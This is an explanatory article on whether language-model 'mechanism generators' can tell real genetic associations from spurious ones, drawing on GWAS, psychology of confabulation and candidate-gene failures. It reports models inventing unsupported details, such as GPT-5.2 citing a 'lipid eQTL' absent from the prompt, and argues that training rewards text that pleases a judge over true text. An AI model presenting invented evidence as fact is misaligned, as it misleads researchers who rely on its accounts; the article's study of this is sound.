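# Can AI Mechanism Generators Tell Real Associations from Spurious Ones?

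## What a mechanism generator does, and what it means to test one on false associations

A mechanism generator is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a statistical association and returns a mechanism story, which is an account, true or not, of how the association might come about. Much of the published work is in genetics, where studies have linked tens of thousands of places in the human genome to diseases and other traits, but the statistics alone rarely show why a link exists. A language model can suggest a reason within a minute. However, it might suggest an equally good reason for a link that does not exist, and if so, a good reason is not evidence that a link is real.

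In *V2G*, for example, Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the name of a trait, the blood level of LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and four genes near a spot on chromosome 2 where people's DNA varies along with that level. Each gene came with a score from an earlier stage of their software and two flags, which were the same for all four genes. The model had to rank the genes, give each a probability and a reason of at most twenty words, and add one sentence on the biological mechanism. The software had scored the gene TDRD15 highest because it lies closest to the spot. In all five runs, GPT-5.2 ranked APOB first instead, on the grounds that APOB supplies the structural protein of LDL particles.

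That is the accepted answer. But one of the stored reasons also cited a "lipid eQTL", which suggests evidence about the gene's activity in some fat-related tissue. The prompt mentioned no tissue, and the model added that detail based on the name of the trait.

### Associations, loci and gene sets

Two things are associated when they occur together more often, or less often, than they would if they were unrelated. In genetics, one of the two is usually a variant, a place in the DNA where people differ, often by a single chemical letter. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the whole genome for association with a trait. Each study covers between 500,000 and one million sites, according to the British health service's Genomics Education Programme. Researchers then typically use the associated variants to search for nearby ones that contribute directly to the trait, according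 to *Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). In a candidate gene study, researchers instead test only a few genes, chosen beforehand because a mechanism seems plausible.

A GWAS hit rarely points to a single gene. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so harmless variants near the one responsible also show the association. The study therefore finds a locus, a stretch of the genome that often holds several genes. In *Large language models identify causal genes in complex trait GWAS*, Shringarpure, Wang and colleagues treated every protein-coding gene within 500,000 letters on either side of the lead variant as a candidate. A gene's distance from the variant is a poor guide to whether it is the causal one, since most of these variants act by turning genes up or down, sometimes from far away,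 rather than by altering proteins.

Other experiments yield a gene set, which is a list of genes thought to share a function or found together in an experiment, such as the genes that become more active after a viral infection. Researchers then ask what the genes have in common. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave a November 2023 version of GPT-4 a list of 16 genes whose proteins interact. GPT-4 named the group "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes" (these complexes mark proteins for destruction), reported a confidence of 0.85 and wrote an essay several paragraphs long.

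According to the essay, twelve of the genes fitted the theme. The other four, a family called the WNK kinases, fitted less well. GPT-4 wrote that they "do not directly interact" with the machinery, proposed an indirect link, and concluded that all the proteins work together to control protein breakdown. Hu and colleagues regard the link for one of the four, WNK1, as speculative.

### From input to story

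Programs that propose connections are older than language models. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, trace them to Swanson's work in 1986, which connected the literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. One early tool, ARROWSMITH, looked for intermediate terms that two separate bodies of papers shared. The scientist still had to work out whether the terms amounted to an explanation, whereas a language model also writes the explanation.

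A researcher usually puts an input, often only names, in a prompt, and the model writes an explanation and, in many systems, a confidence score. Shringarpure and colleagues supplied the trait and an alphabetical list of the genes at the locus, and asked for the likely causal gene, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason of 50 words or less. Their prompt didn't include the strength of the association or the number of people in the study. Without those statistics, a model can only use what it learned in training about the gene and the trait to tell a real link from a false one, if it can do so at all.

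Prompts differ in whether they allow abstention, which means declining to give a mechanism because none is supported. Hu and colleagues told the model to return a confidence score of zero and the name "system of unrelated proteins" if the genes were not sufficiently related. GeneNetwork, a public genetics resource, has a prompt for judging whether a gene affects a trait, and it instructs the model to state when the nature of the involvement is unclear. The prompt in *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation* (2026) rules out genes with weak or indirect evidence before it asks for one or two sentences leading from gene to mechanism to phenotype (the observable trait). The V2G prompt did not allow abstention, so GPT-5.2 had to rank every candidate and supply a mechanism.

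A generator that cannot abstain will produce an explanation for every input, even when there is nothing to explain, so only the confidence score or the quality of the explanation could distinguish those inputs from real associations. Statisticians face the same problem. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for drawing biological hypotheses from DNA and RNA sequences, includes a control that runs the software on scrambled labels. It notes that a procedure designed to return a fixed number of features will return that number from scrambled data too.

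The confidence score also needs care, because in these systems the model writes it as text and nobody calculates it from the data. GPT-4's scores bunched so tightly that Hu and colleagues based their confidence bands on how the scores were distributed: 0.87 and above was high, 0.82 to 0.86 was medium, and anything lower but above zero was low. The 0.85 for the 16 genes was therefore a medium score, though it sounds close to certain. Baichoo and colleagues chose not to measure confidence with their model's probabilities, which did not have to add up to one across the genes at a locus.

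*Affinage* (2026) contains a mechanism narrative for each of 19,293 human protein-coding genes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the narratives from findings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had extracted from published papers. They describe genes and do not explain particular associations, but other software can use them as input.

### Chance, confounding and the wrong gene

People often run together three quite different failures.

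The association may be due to chance. A study that tested a million unrelated variants at the usual 5% significance threshold would return about 50,000 hits for a trait with no genetic basis. Geneticists therefore use a much stricter threshold, conventionally five in a hundred million, but false associations still occur. *Genetic Diagnosis and Discovery Enabled by Large Language Models* (Tu, Saab and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a major barrier in both mouse and human studies. It says a GWAS returns the true cause along with several false ones, because the pattern of variants in a commonly inherited region can match any trait by chance.

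An association may also be real but confounded, meaning that a third factor produces it. Suppose a study pools people from East Asia and Europe and tests which genetic variants are associated with eating with chopsticks. Any variant that is more common in East Asia will show an association, and a second study with the same mix of people will find it again, even though the variant has no effect on chopstick use. Geneticists adjust for ancestry to prevent this, but how well that works depends on how well they have measured ancestry. A larger sample does not remove confounding, though it usually helps rule out associations that are due to chance.

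In the remaining case, the locus does affect the trait, but the explanation gives the wrong gene or the wrong mechanism. The best-known example is an obesity locus inside the gene FTO, where the variants act on a more distant gene, IRX3. Models make this mistake too. When Shringarpure and colleagues asked about levels of the blood protein complement component 4 in newborns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, named the gene C4A at every locus and was wrong each time. C4A is the well-known gene for that protein, but the genetic evidence supported other genes. The mechanism can also be wrong when the gene is not in dispute. In a test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 described the gene WDTC1 as helping to regulate the cell cycle and cell death, when its known role is in tagging proteins and forming fat.

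The term "spurious association" covers associations produced by chance, confounding, or other biases in how a study was done. It does not cover real associations that are explained by the wrong gene.

Researchers test a generator on false associations by giving it a null input, which is built so that there is nothing to explain. The input may be a list of genes drawn at random, a contaminated gene set (a real set in which random genes have replaced some or all of the members), or a shuffled association, made by assigning one trait's genes to another trait. These inputs imitate chance findings but not confounding, because random drawing and shuffling destroy the regularity that makes a confounded link look convincing. Testing a generator on confounding would require associations that held up statistically but later turned out to have another cause.

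Naming the right gene is a separate skill, and researchers measure it at loci where independent evidence has already identified the gene. The main benchmarks in *V2G* and in the work of Shringarpure and colleagues use such loci. The researchers take the association at every one of these loci to be real, so a high score doesn't show what the model would write about a false association.

Fact-checking does not settle that either. For Hu and colleagues, four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays on 20 gene sets and verified 354 of them, or 88%. This is decent evidence that most of the sentences are true, but a generator could still combine true sentences about a dozen unrelated genes into a false account of what unites them. Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives a fluent but false explanation without being aware of making it up. It is hard to say whether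 sincerity and awareness mean anything for a language model, but the output can look much the same.

### Counting hits and false alarms

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester decides in advance what counts as a convincing story, such as one with a confidence above some cut-off or one that an expert reader finds convincing. The tester then gives the generator 100 real associations and 100 null inputs, mixed together and unlabelled.

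| | Convincing story | No convincing story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real association | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Null input | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of real associations that receive a convincing story, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of null inputs that receive one, here 60%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, 1.5, which is the factor by which a convincing story should multiply the odds that an association is real. The table measures discriminative power, which is how well the output separates real associations from null ones. When a system gives graded scores, testers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real association scores above a randomly chosen null one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

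The hit rate is of little use on its own. A generator that produced convincing stories for 95 of the real associations and 95 of the null inputs would look excellent to anyone who tried it only on real ones. But its likelihood ratio would be 1, so a convincing story from it should not change how strongly a reader believes the association is real.

How much to believe also depends on the base rate, the share of associations that are real before anyone tells a story. In the invented test it is 50%, because the tester made it so. Of the 150 convincing stories, 90 concern real associations, so a convincing story lifts the chance from 50% to 60%. (A missing story is informative as well: only 10 of those 50 cases are real, or 20%.)

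Now take a field in which one reported association in ten is real. Among 1,000 of them, the same generator tells convincing stories for 90 of the 100 real ones and 540 of the 900 false ones. Only 90 out of 630 convincing stories, about 14%, concern something real. The shortcut is to work in odds, the number of real cases for each false one:

odds after the story = odds before the story × likelihood ratio

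Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, which is again about 14%.

A more selective generator might explain only 60 of the 100 real associations and 5 of the 100 null inputs. Its likelihood ratio would be 12, so in the same field a convincing story from it would raise the chance that an association is real from 10% to about 57%. But it would produce no convincing story for 40 of every 100 real associations, which matters to a laboratory looking for leads.

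Researchers disagree about which of these generators the existing ones resemble, and about how much it matters. One view is that a mechanism can be made up for anything. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) supports this view with a model that produced incorrect biochemistry after it was given permuted column names for a biochemical data table. Another view is that models with enough knowledge can tell real associations from false ones, which Shringarpure and colleagues inferred partly from a considerable drop in accuracy when they shuffled the traits. A third is that the model should propose a mechanism and a separate test should decide whether it is right. Tu and colleagues took this approach when Google's Med-PaLM 2 picked one of 14 genes as a cause of deafness in a strain of mice. They then bred mice with the gene repaired to see whether the animals could hear.

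## The case that a mechanism can be told for anything

A sceptic of mechanism generators can accept that most of what a model writes about a gene is true and still expect it to write something equally convincing about any other gene. A convincing mechanism would then be about as likely for a spurious association as for a real one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

Decades of psychology experiments support this view by showing that people readily explain things that are not true. A more recent argument about probability also supports it, and applies to any system that is good at sounding plausible.

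### Reasons for findings that are false

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study that, according to the Social Science Research Council, covered the attitudes of more than half a million soldiers. He began with a list of findings. Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* quotes three of them: better-educated men had more neurotic symptoms than less educated men, men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the South Sea Islands climate.

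All three sound too obvious to be worth a large study. According to Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor*, Lazarsfeld expected readers to explain country men's better adjustment by their being used to gruelling work and harsh living conditions. But every statement on the list was "the direct opposite of what actually was found". Less educated soldiers were more neurotic, and city men adjusted better than country men. Southerners adjusted to the heat no better than Northerners, so anyone who had attributed their advantage to a hot childhood had supplied a mechanism for a difference that did not exist.

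Lazarsfeld made his point in a book review and did not test anyone. Two researchers later did, using findings about classroom teaching. Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, showed 12 findings to 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some tried to pick the real finding from a pair of opposites. Others rated how obvious a single finding was, without knowing whether it was real or reversed. The volunteers could not always tell real findings from reversed ones, and adding an explanation tended to make a finding seem more obvious.

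Townsend (1995), in *Effects of Accuracy and Plausibility in Predicting Results of Research Findings*, gave 220 educational psychology students 16 findings, half of them false. The students were as likely to predict the false findings as the real ones, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A supporting explanation tended to increase agreement here too, and practising teachers responded much like everyone else. The Stanford education professor Nathaniel Gage concluded from earlier studies of this kind that people find "almost any reasonable statement made about human behavior" obvious (quoted in Education Week's *Column One*, 1991).

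In those studies the researchers supplied the explanations. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had people write their own, then examined their beliefs. They gave Stanford undergraduates two short case files, one on a successful firefighter and one on an unsuccessful one. Each file contained the man's answers to five dilemmas between a risky and a cautious course of action. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter had made the risky choices, and the other half read that he had made the cautious ones.

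In the first experiment, 60 students wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found, and they did so easily whichever direction it ran. Students who had seen the risk-taker succeed often described a firefighter who braves great danger to save people from a fire while a timid colleague stands by. Those who had seen the cautious man succeed often described a firefighter who weighs the risks before acting, while a rash colleague plunges in and endangers everyone. Two thirds of the students then learned from a detailed note that the experimenters had made up the evidence and did not know the true relationship. The two groups still believed different things. The note narrowed the difference, but not by a statistically significant amount.

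A second experiment, with 60 other students, separated the effect of explaining from the effect of seeing the files. At the end, the students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The figures below are the difference between the two predictions, in percentage points. A positive number means the students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

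| | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious man succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told that the files were false; wrote no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned that the files were false | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned that the files were false; wrote no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Among students who knew that the evidence was worthless, the gap in belief was almost twice as large for those who had explained it. Each cell had only ten students, and the extra effect of explaining was not significant on one of the three measures of belief, though it was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined all three.

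Anderson and colleagues attribute the effect to two properties of explanations. People build an explanation to fit the evidence, so it is unsurprising that it fits. Once built, the explanation no longer depends on that evidence, so it can still make the relationship seem real after the evidence is discredited. One student, who had seen the risk-taker succeed, warned the experimenters that their study would fail because nobody could believe the opposite. Anderson and colleagues accept that a student may have had a decent reason to keep believing, since false evidence can remind someone of a real cause. But the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students first thought.

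They also suggested a remedy: having people explain the opposite result as well. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, tried this with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four studies, some without the results, some with the results, and some with the results and an explanation. Everyone then explained how each study might have come out differently, for example why early exposure to television might lower the risk of language delay. The results and explanations had little effect on how surprising people found a study or how likely they thought it was to replicate. Munnich and colleagues suspect that the exercise had removed the bias, although they had no group that skipped it. This is some evidence that an explanation need not persuade everyone who hears it. Participants still came up with reasons for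 results that had not occurred, so the study does not suggest that explanations are hard to find.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people usually can't directly observe what caused their judgements, so when asked, they name a cause that seems plausible. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one (PsyBlog, *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*). No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2020).

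Philosophers still argue over what this shows about introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings misidentify what the shoppers were supposed to be introspecting on. A less famous part of the theory matters more for mechanism generators. Nisbett and Wilson held that people do sometimes report the right cause, but only because it happens to be plausible. On this account, the same process produces correct and incorrect explanations, and the person giving them cannot feel the difference.

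The stocking experiment showed a pattern across many shoppers, but could not show that any particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported in a later interview.

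Participants who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Three raters who did not know which reports followed a swap scored all the reports for emotion, detail and certainty. Johansson and colleagues found no difference between the real and swapped cases on any of these measures, so how confident or specific a reason sounded would have been little help in identifying the false ones. A few reports did reveal the swap. For example, one participant praised the smile of a woman with a solemn face, evidently remembering the original choice. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps and were afraid to say so.

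The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients is the most extreme case. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In a test described in 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then chose matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, but the speaking half had not been shown the snow. The patient explained without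 hesitation that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The result is hard to dismiss, though few such patients exist.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Part of this evidence applies directly to mechanism generators, because the readers of machine-written explanations are people. If being given an explanation makes people more inclined to accept a finding, whether or not it is true, then an explanation written by a language model presumably has the same effect. A researcher who reads a good mechanism for an association and learns a year later that the association was a statistical accident is in much the same position as the firefighter students.

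It is less clear whether the generator behaves like the people in these experiments. Choice blindness and the split-brain cases concern people explaining themselves, so the closest parallel is a model explaining its own output. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such an explanation is just more predicted text, because the model has no record of its own computation to consult. Sarkar was writing about the models of 2023 and early 2024. Even if the argument holds for current models, it applies only to GPT-5.2's account of why it ranked APOB first in the cholesterol example. That account could be wrong even if APOB does affect cholesterol.

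Lazarsfeld's readers and the firefighter students are better comparisons because they were explaining facts about the world. The process that Nisbett and Wilson describe is also a better comparison. A model given only the names of a gene and a trait has to rely on plausibility, so it will be right when the truth is plausible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when it named C4A, the obvious gene, at every locus for the blood protein that C4A encodes.

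But the Stanford undergraduates had no special knowledge of firefighting, and common sense can easily explain why either courage or caution would help. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of published genetics, which might make one story much easier for it to generate than the other. Townsend's teachers gained little from their experience, but knowledge may be more useful in molecular biology, where many facts are more precise than those about classrooms.

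The experimenters also asked for reasons in a way that assumed there were some. Researchers can explicitly allow a model to answer that there is no mechanism, and count how often it does so with random inputs. The students still held their beliefs after the debriefing, but a model doesn't carry a belief from one conversation to the next unless someone feeds the old story back in. The psychology findings make a high false-alarm rate easy to imagine, but researchers can't use them to calculate the rate for any model.

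### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. They work on reconstructing images from brain activity, a field in which a generated picture can look superb even when almost none of it comes from the brain data. They argue from the likelihood ratio that the hit rate is often already close to its maximum of 1, so nearly all of any increase in the ratio has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate from 0.9 to 1 increases the ratio by only 11%, while halving the false-alarm rate doubles it.

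Kamitani and Shirakawa think the way developers train language models raises the false-alarm rate. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. Both steps reward text that seems right to people. Unless developers also add a way to check the answers, neither step directly rewards text for being true, so the model learns to write convincingly even when what it writes is false. They regard hallucination as normal operation for a system trained this way.

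This is a good reason to expect more false alarms, but it does not show that they become as common as hits. The same training also teaches facts. Texts about cholesterol mention APOB more often than they mention a random gene because APOB matters to cholesterol, and a model that imitates them learns some of this. Kamitani and Shirakawa grant that plausibility and truth are loosely correlated. As evidence that text can be plausible without being true, they cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which reviewers mistook 32% of the abstracts written by an early version of ChatGPT for genuine ones. That experiment tested whether people can recognise machine-written text, not whether they can recognise false claims.

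Kamitani and Shirakawa call the resulting error "phantom evidence". When a reader sees a coherent account linking some gene to asthma, the fit feels unlikely to be luck because the model could have written so many things that made no sense. The reader is treating the story as one success among N possibilities, where N is huge. But the model almost never writes the senseless ones. If it produces a convincing story for a null input with probability g, the effective number of possibilities is only 1/g.

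In the running example, N is a million, g is 0.02 and the hit rate is 0.9. The reader behaves as if the likelihood ratio were 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000. The actual ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.02, or 45, so the reader overestimates the evidence by a factor of 20,000.

That factor depends on N, which nobody can observe. A reader who imagined a billion possibilities would be wrong by a factor of 20 million, even with the same model and story. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge this, and say that the overestimate is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. The figure of 45 does not have this problem, because g can be measured.

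### Picking the best of many attempts

A ratio of 45 would raise the chance that an association is real from 10% to 83%. However, that ratio applies to a single attempt, and people seldom stop at one. They reword the prompt, try another model or ask about a different tissue, and then keep the explanation they like best.

The effect on the false-alarm rate follows from a short calculation. On a null input, one attempt produces a convincing story with probability g and fails to do so with probability 1 − g. If the attempts are independent, all m of them fail with probability (1 − g)^m. The chance of getting at least one convincing story is whatever remains:

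false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − g)^m

With g at 0.02 and m at 20, this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. The likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 0.9/0.33, or about 2.7. The table keeps the hit rate at 0.9, as Kamitani and Shirakawa do. The last column assumes that one association in ten is real before anyone proposes a mechanism.

| Attempts | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a convincingly explained association is real |
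|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 45 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 9.4 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 35 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 10% |

After 35 attempts, a researcher is more likely than not to have a convincing story for an association that does not exist. After 100, the story provides almost no evidence that the association is real, although it may read just as well as one that someone else got on the first try. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell how many attempts it took.

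Keeping the hit rate fixed slightly understates the generator's performance, because extra attempts should help with real associations too. Twenty independent attempts would raise the hit rate from 0.9 to almost exactly 1, but this would only raise the ratio from 2.7 to 3.0.

The assumption of independence matters more. Twenty runs of the same prompt are not twenty independent attempts. GPT-5.2, for example, ranked APOB first in all five of its runs. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore define m as the *effective* number of independent attempts, which may be far below the number actually made. There is no unique way to count it, and they present the formula as a way to show where false alarms come from, not to estimate them exactly. Correlation between attempts also limits how much evidence can accumulate. They calculate that if any two convincing stories from one model have a correlation of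 0.1, a thousand of them are worth only about ten independent ones.

Their full formula includes leakage, which occurs when the system already contains the answer that a test is meant to check. They replace g with (1 − λ)g + λr, where λ is the degree of leakage and r is the chance that a leaked attempt produces a convincing story for a null input. Their running example sets λ to zero. Invented values of 0.1 for λ and 0.9 for r would raise the false-alarm rate of a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.108 and lower the ratio from 45 to about 8. Leakage is a realistic worry for mechanism generators. If a false association was published with a proposed mechanism, a model may have been trained on the paper and can repeat the mechanism.

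Fixing the prompt and the standard of judgement in advance reduces selection but does nothing about leakage, which requires testing on material the model cannot have seen. Any test on null inputs must also repeat the whole procedure that users follow. In the running example, a tester who ran the generator once on each null input would report a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the rate for users who picked the best of 20 stories would be 33%.

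### Why polishing a story adds no evidence

If a researcher asks the model to make a thin story clearer, fuller and better organised, the new version will probably convince more people. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that it cannot contain any more evidence, citing a theorem from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Whether the association is real affects the data, the data determine the story, and the story determines the reader's verdict. If each step depends only on the one before it, no step can carry more information about the association than the previous step did, so rewriting the story cannot add any.

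Polishing can also make the reader's verdict less informative. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that rough drafts convince readers for 60% of real associations and 20% of null inputs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If polishing raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the ratio drops to 1.06, even though the generator now looks better when tested only on real associations. Having a second model grade the story adds nothing if that model sees only the text and has no independent information to check it against.

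The theorem applies less neatly to the first draft. It assumes that everything the story contains about the association came from the data, but a language model also uses what it learned from the literature, some of which may bear on the question. If an independent laboratory once showed that disabling a gene in mice changes the trait, and the story draws on that result, then the story contains real evidence that the association study did not. Kamitani and Shirakawa's chain does not describe such a case, and when they discuss information from outside the data, they mostly mean leaked answers. So the theorem shows that restyling is worthless as evidence, but not that the original story was.

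### Where the argument weakens

Kamitani and Shirakawa chose the numbers in the running example for illustration, not from a test of a mechanism generator. A g of 0.02 favors the generator, since it makes a single unselected story strong evidence. Someone who believes that a mechanism can be told for anything must think that g is much higher. With a g of 0.6, as in the invented test of the previous section, three attempts would produce a convincing story for 94% of null inputs.

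The strength of the evidence also depends on how the output is judged. In brain imaging, Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, so realism has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. They then consider testing the same pictures by whether someone can use the reconstruction to pick the original out of 100 candidates. A genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one only 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. This is an important concession, because a generator's output could be useless as evidence when readers judge its general quality, but strong evidence when they judge it by something a false story would rarely get right.

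Stricter tests reject some real associations along with the spurious ones, as Kamitani and Shirakawa also acknowledge. The hit rate therefore falls and can no longer be treated as fixed near 1. The aim is then to make the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate as large as possible, and a very low false-alarm rate is no use if hardly any real associations pass.

They consider the argument strongest where outputs are open-ended and judged by impression, as in hypothesis generation. They consider it weakest where outputs are easy to check and hard to fake, as with a computer-checked proof, a prediction about fresh data or an experiment whose criteria were fixed beforehand. A paragraph on how a gene might cause a disease is judged by impression when someone reads it, but it can be checked if it makes a prediction that a laboratory can test. They add that a system with a likelihood ratio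 of 1 may still be very useful as a source of ideas.

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that as models improve, their convincing stories will be true more often only if training ties persuasiveness to truth. When developers train a model against a judge that sees only the text, the model learns to satisfy the judge. Developers avoid this in mathematics and programming by using answers that a computer can check, but few proposed disease mechanisms come with such answers. A model trained to be careful in those fields may also be more careful in biology. The theory doesn't rule this out, and only measurement can settle it.

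Any such measurement will depend on the null inputs. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that a false-alarm rate always applies to a particular kind of false case. A generator might reject a list of randomly drawn genes and still accept a false association that looks sensible. Researchers are most likely to bring it the second kind, and geneticists published many such associations, along with mechanisms to explain them, long before language models existed.

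## Plausible mechanisms for false associations in genetics

In the 1990s and early 2000s, testing the whole genome cost too much, so many researchers looking for disease genes relied on candidate gene studies, which test genes chosen for their biology. Almost every association they published therefore came with a proposed mechanism. Researchers have since retested many of these associations in far larger samples, and the results show roughly how often a proposed mechanism accompanied a false association.

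### Genes chosen for their biology

*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* (Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2018) describes how researchers studying personality and behaviour chose candidate genes based on what they knew of the biology, often focusing on the brain's serotonin and dopamine systems. The favourite candidate for depression was SLC6A4, the serotonin transporter gene. Its protein clears serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells, and common antidepressants work by blocking it. The DNA that controls the gene comes in a short and a long version, and laboratory work suggested that the short one makes the gene less active. This variation was common in the population and easy to detect with the methods of the time.

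Researchers proposed that the short version raises the risk of depression. The same facts could have supported the opposite prediction, because the drugs, which relieve depression, also reduce the transporter's activity.

Early studies found the expected association between the short version of the serotonin transporter gene and depression, but later ones disagreed with each other. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that the short version raised the risk of depression mainly in people who had been through stressful events. This was also plausible, and it accounted for the mixed results, because a study with few stressed participants would miss the effect. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by mid-2018, and many researchers began looking for similar interactions between other genes and the environment.

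### Six out of 166

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a 2002 survey of about 600 reported associations between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six of those 166 (under 4%) replicated consistently.

Some of the other 160 may be real, because most studies were small, and a small study often misses a real effect. The survey also did not rate how plausible each mechanism was. But if a plausible mechanism were strong evidence, a field that chose its genes for their mechanisms should have done better.

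Journals knew about the problem but still gave mechanisms considerable weight. In 1999 the editor of *Nature Genetics* complained about associations that did not replicate, and asked that new papers include either a replication in an independent sample or physiological data supporting a role for the variant. This meant a good enough mechanism could take the place of a second sample.

Patterson and Cardon (2005), in *Replication Publication*, explain why *PLoS Biology* published an association between the gene GAD2 and obesity in December 2003, although the genetic data were "suggestive rather than conclusive". The editors had three reasons: obesity was a major health problem, GAD2 lies in a region of chromosome 10 that geneticists already suspected of containing an obesity gene, and GAD2 helps to make a neurotransmitter involved in controlling food intake. In 2005 a separate team examined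 more of the variation in the gene, in different and much larger groups of people, and could not replicate the association, even though all three reasons were still true. Patterson and Cardon left open the possibility that the populations differed or that another variant nearby was responsible.

### Old candidates in large samples

*The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression by 2013. It also collects the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Five of these covered the short and long versions of the serotonin transporter gene. Three found a significant association and two did not. In the largest, with 6,836 patients, the estimated increase in the odds of depression was only 9%.

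Of the 26 genes with a meta-analysis, seven had at least one significant result. Chance would produce only one or two if each gene had a single meta-analysis, but Flint and Kendler judged the results to be false positives. The significant variants multiplied the odds of depression by an average of 1.35 (the odds ratio). The largest genome-wide study at the time, with 9,240 patients, had a better than 80% chance of detecting a common variant with an odds ratio above 1.2, but it found none. Pooling studies does little to prevent false positives if researchers published mainly the positive studies.

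Comparing candidate genes with other genes tests plausibility more directly. If a good mechanism were a sign of a real association, genes chosen for their mechanisms should show real associations more often than other genes. If both groups show them equally often, being a plausible candidate has a likelihood ratio of 1.

*No Evidence That Schizophrenia Candidate Genes Are More Associated With Schizophrenia* (Johnson, Border and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for schizophrenia, using data from the largest genome-wide study then available. As a group, the most-studied candidate genes were no more associated with schizophrenia than control sets of other genes. A few candidates were significantly associated, but many genes that nobody had proposed had stronger associations. This comparison could miss a small advantage for the candidates, but not the large one that researchers had assumed.

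In 2019, some of the same researchers tested the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies. Their preregistered analyses used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on how they measured depression. The 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. The serotonin transporter variant had no detectable effect on any of seven measures of depression, and no interaction with trauma or poverty passed even a lenient threshold.

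Childhood abuse raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 66% in these data, so the measures were good enough to detect a known cause. Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely to find the effects of these genes. The researchers also simulated a study in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the traumas, and it would still have detected effects large enough for small studies to find. Two genes were partial exceptions. A variant in COMT changed the severity of symptoms by less than 2%, and DRD2 showed an association in one sample but not in the other.

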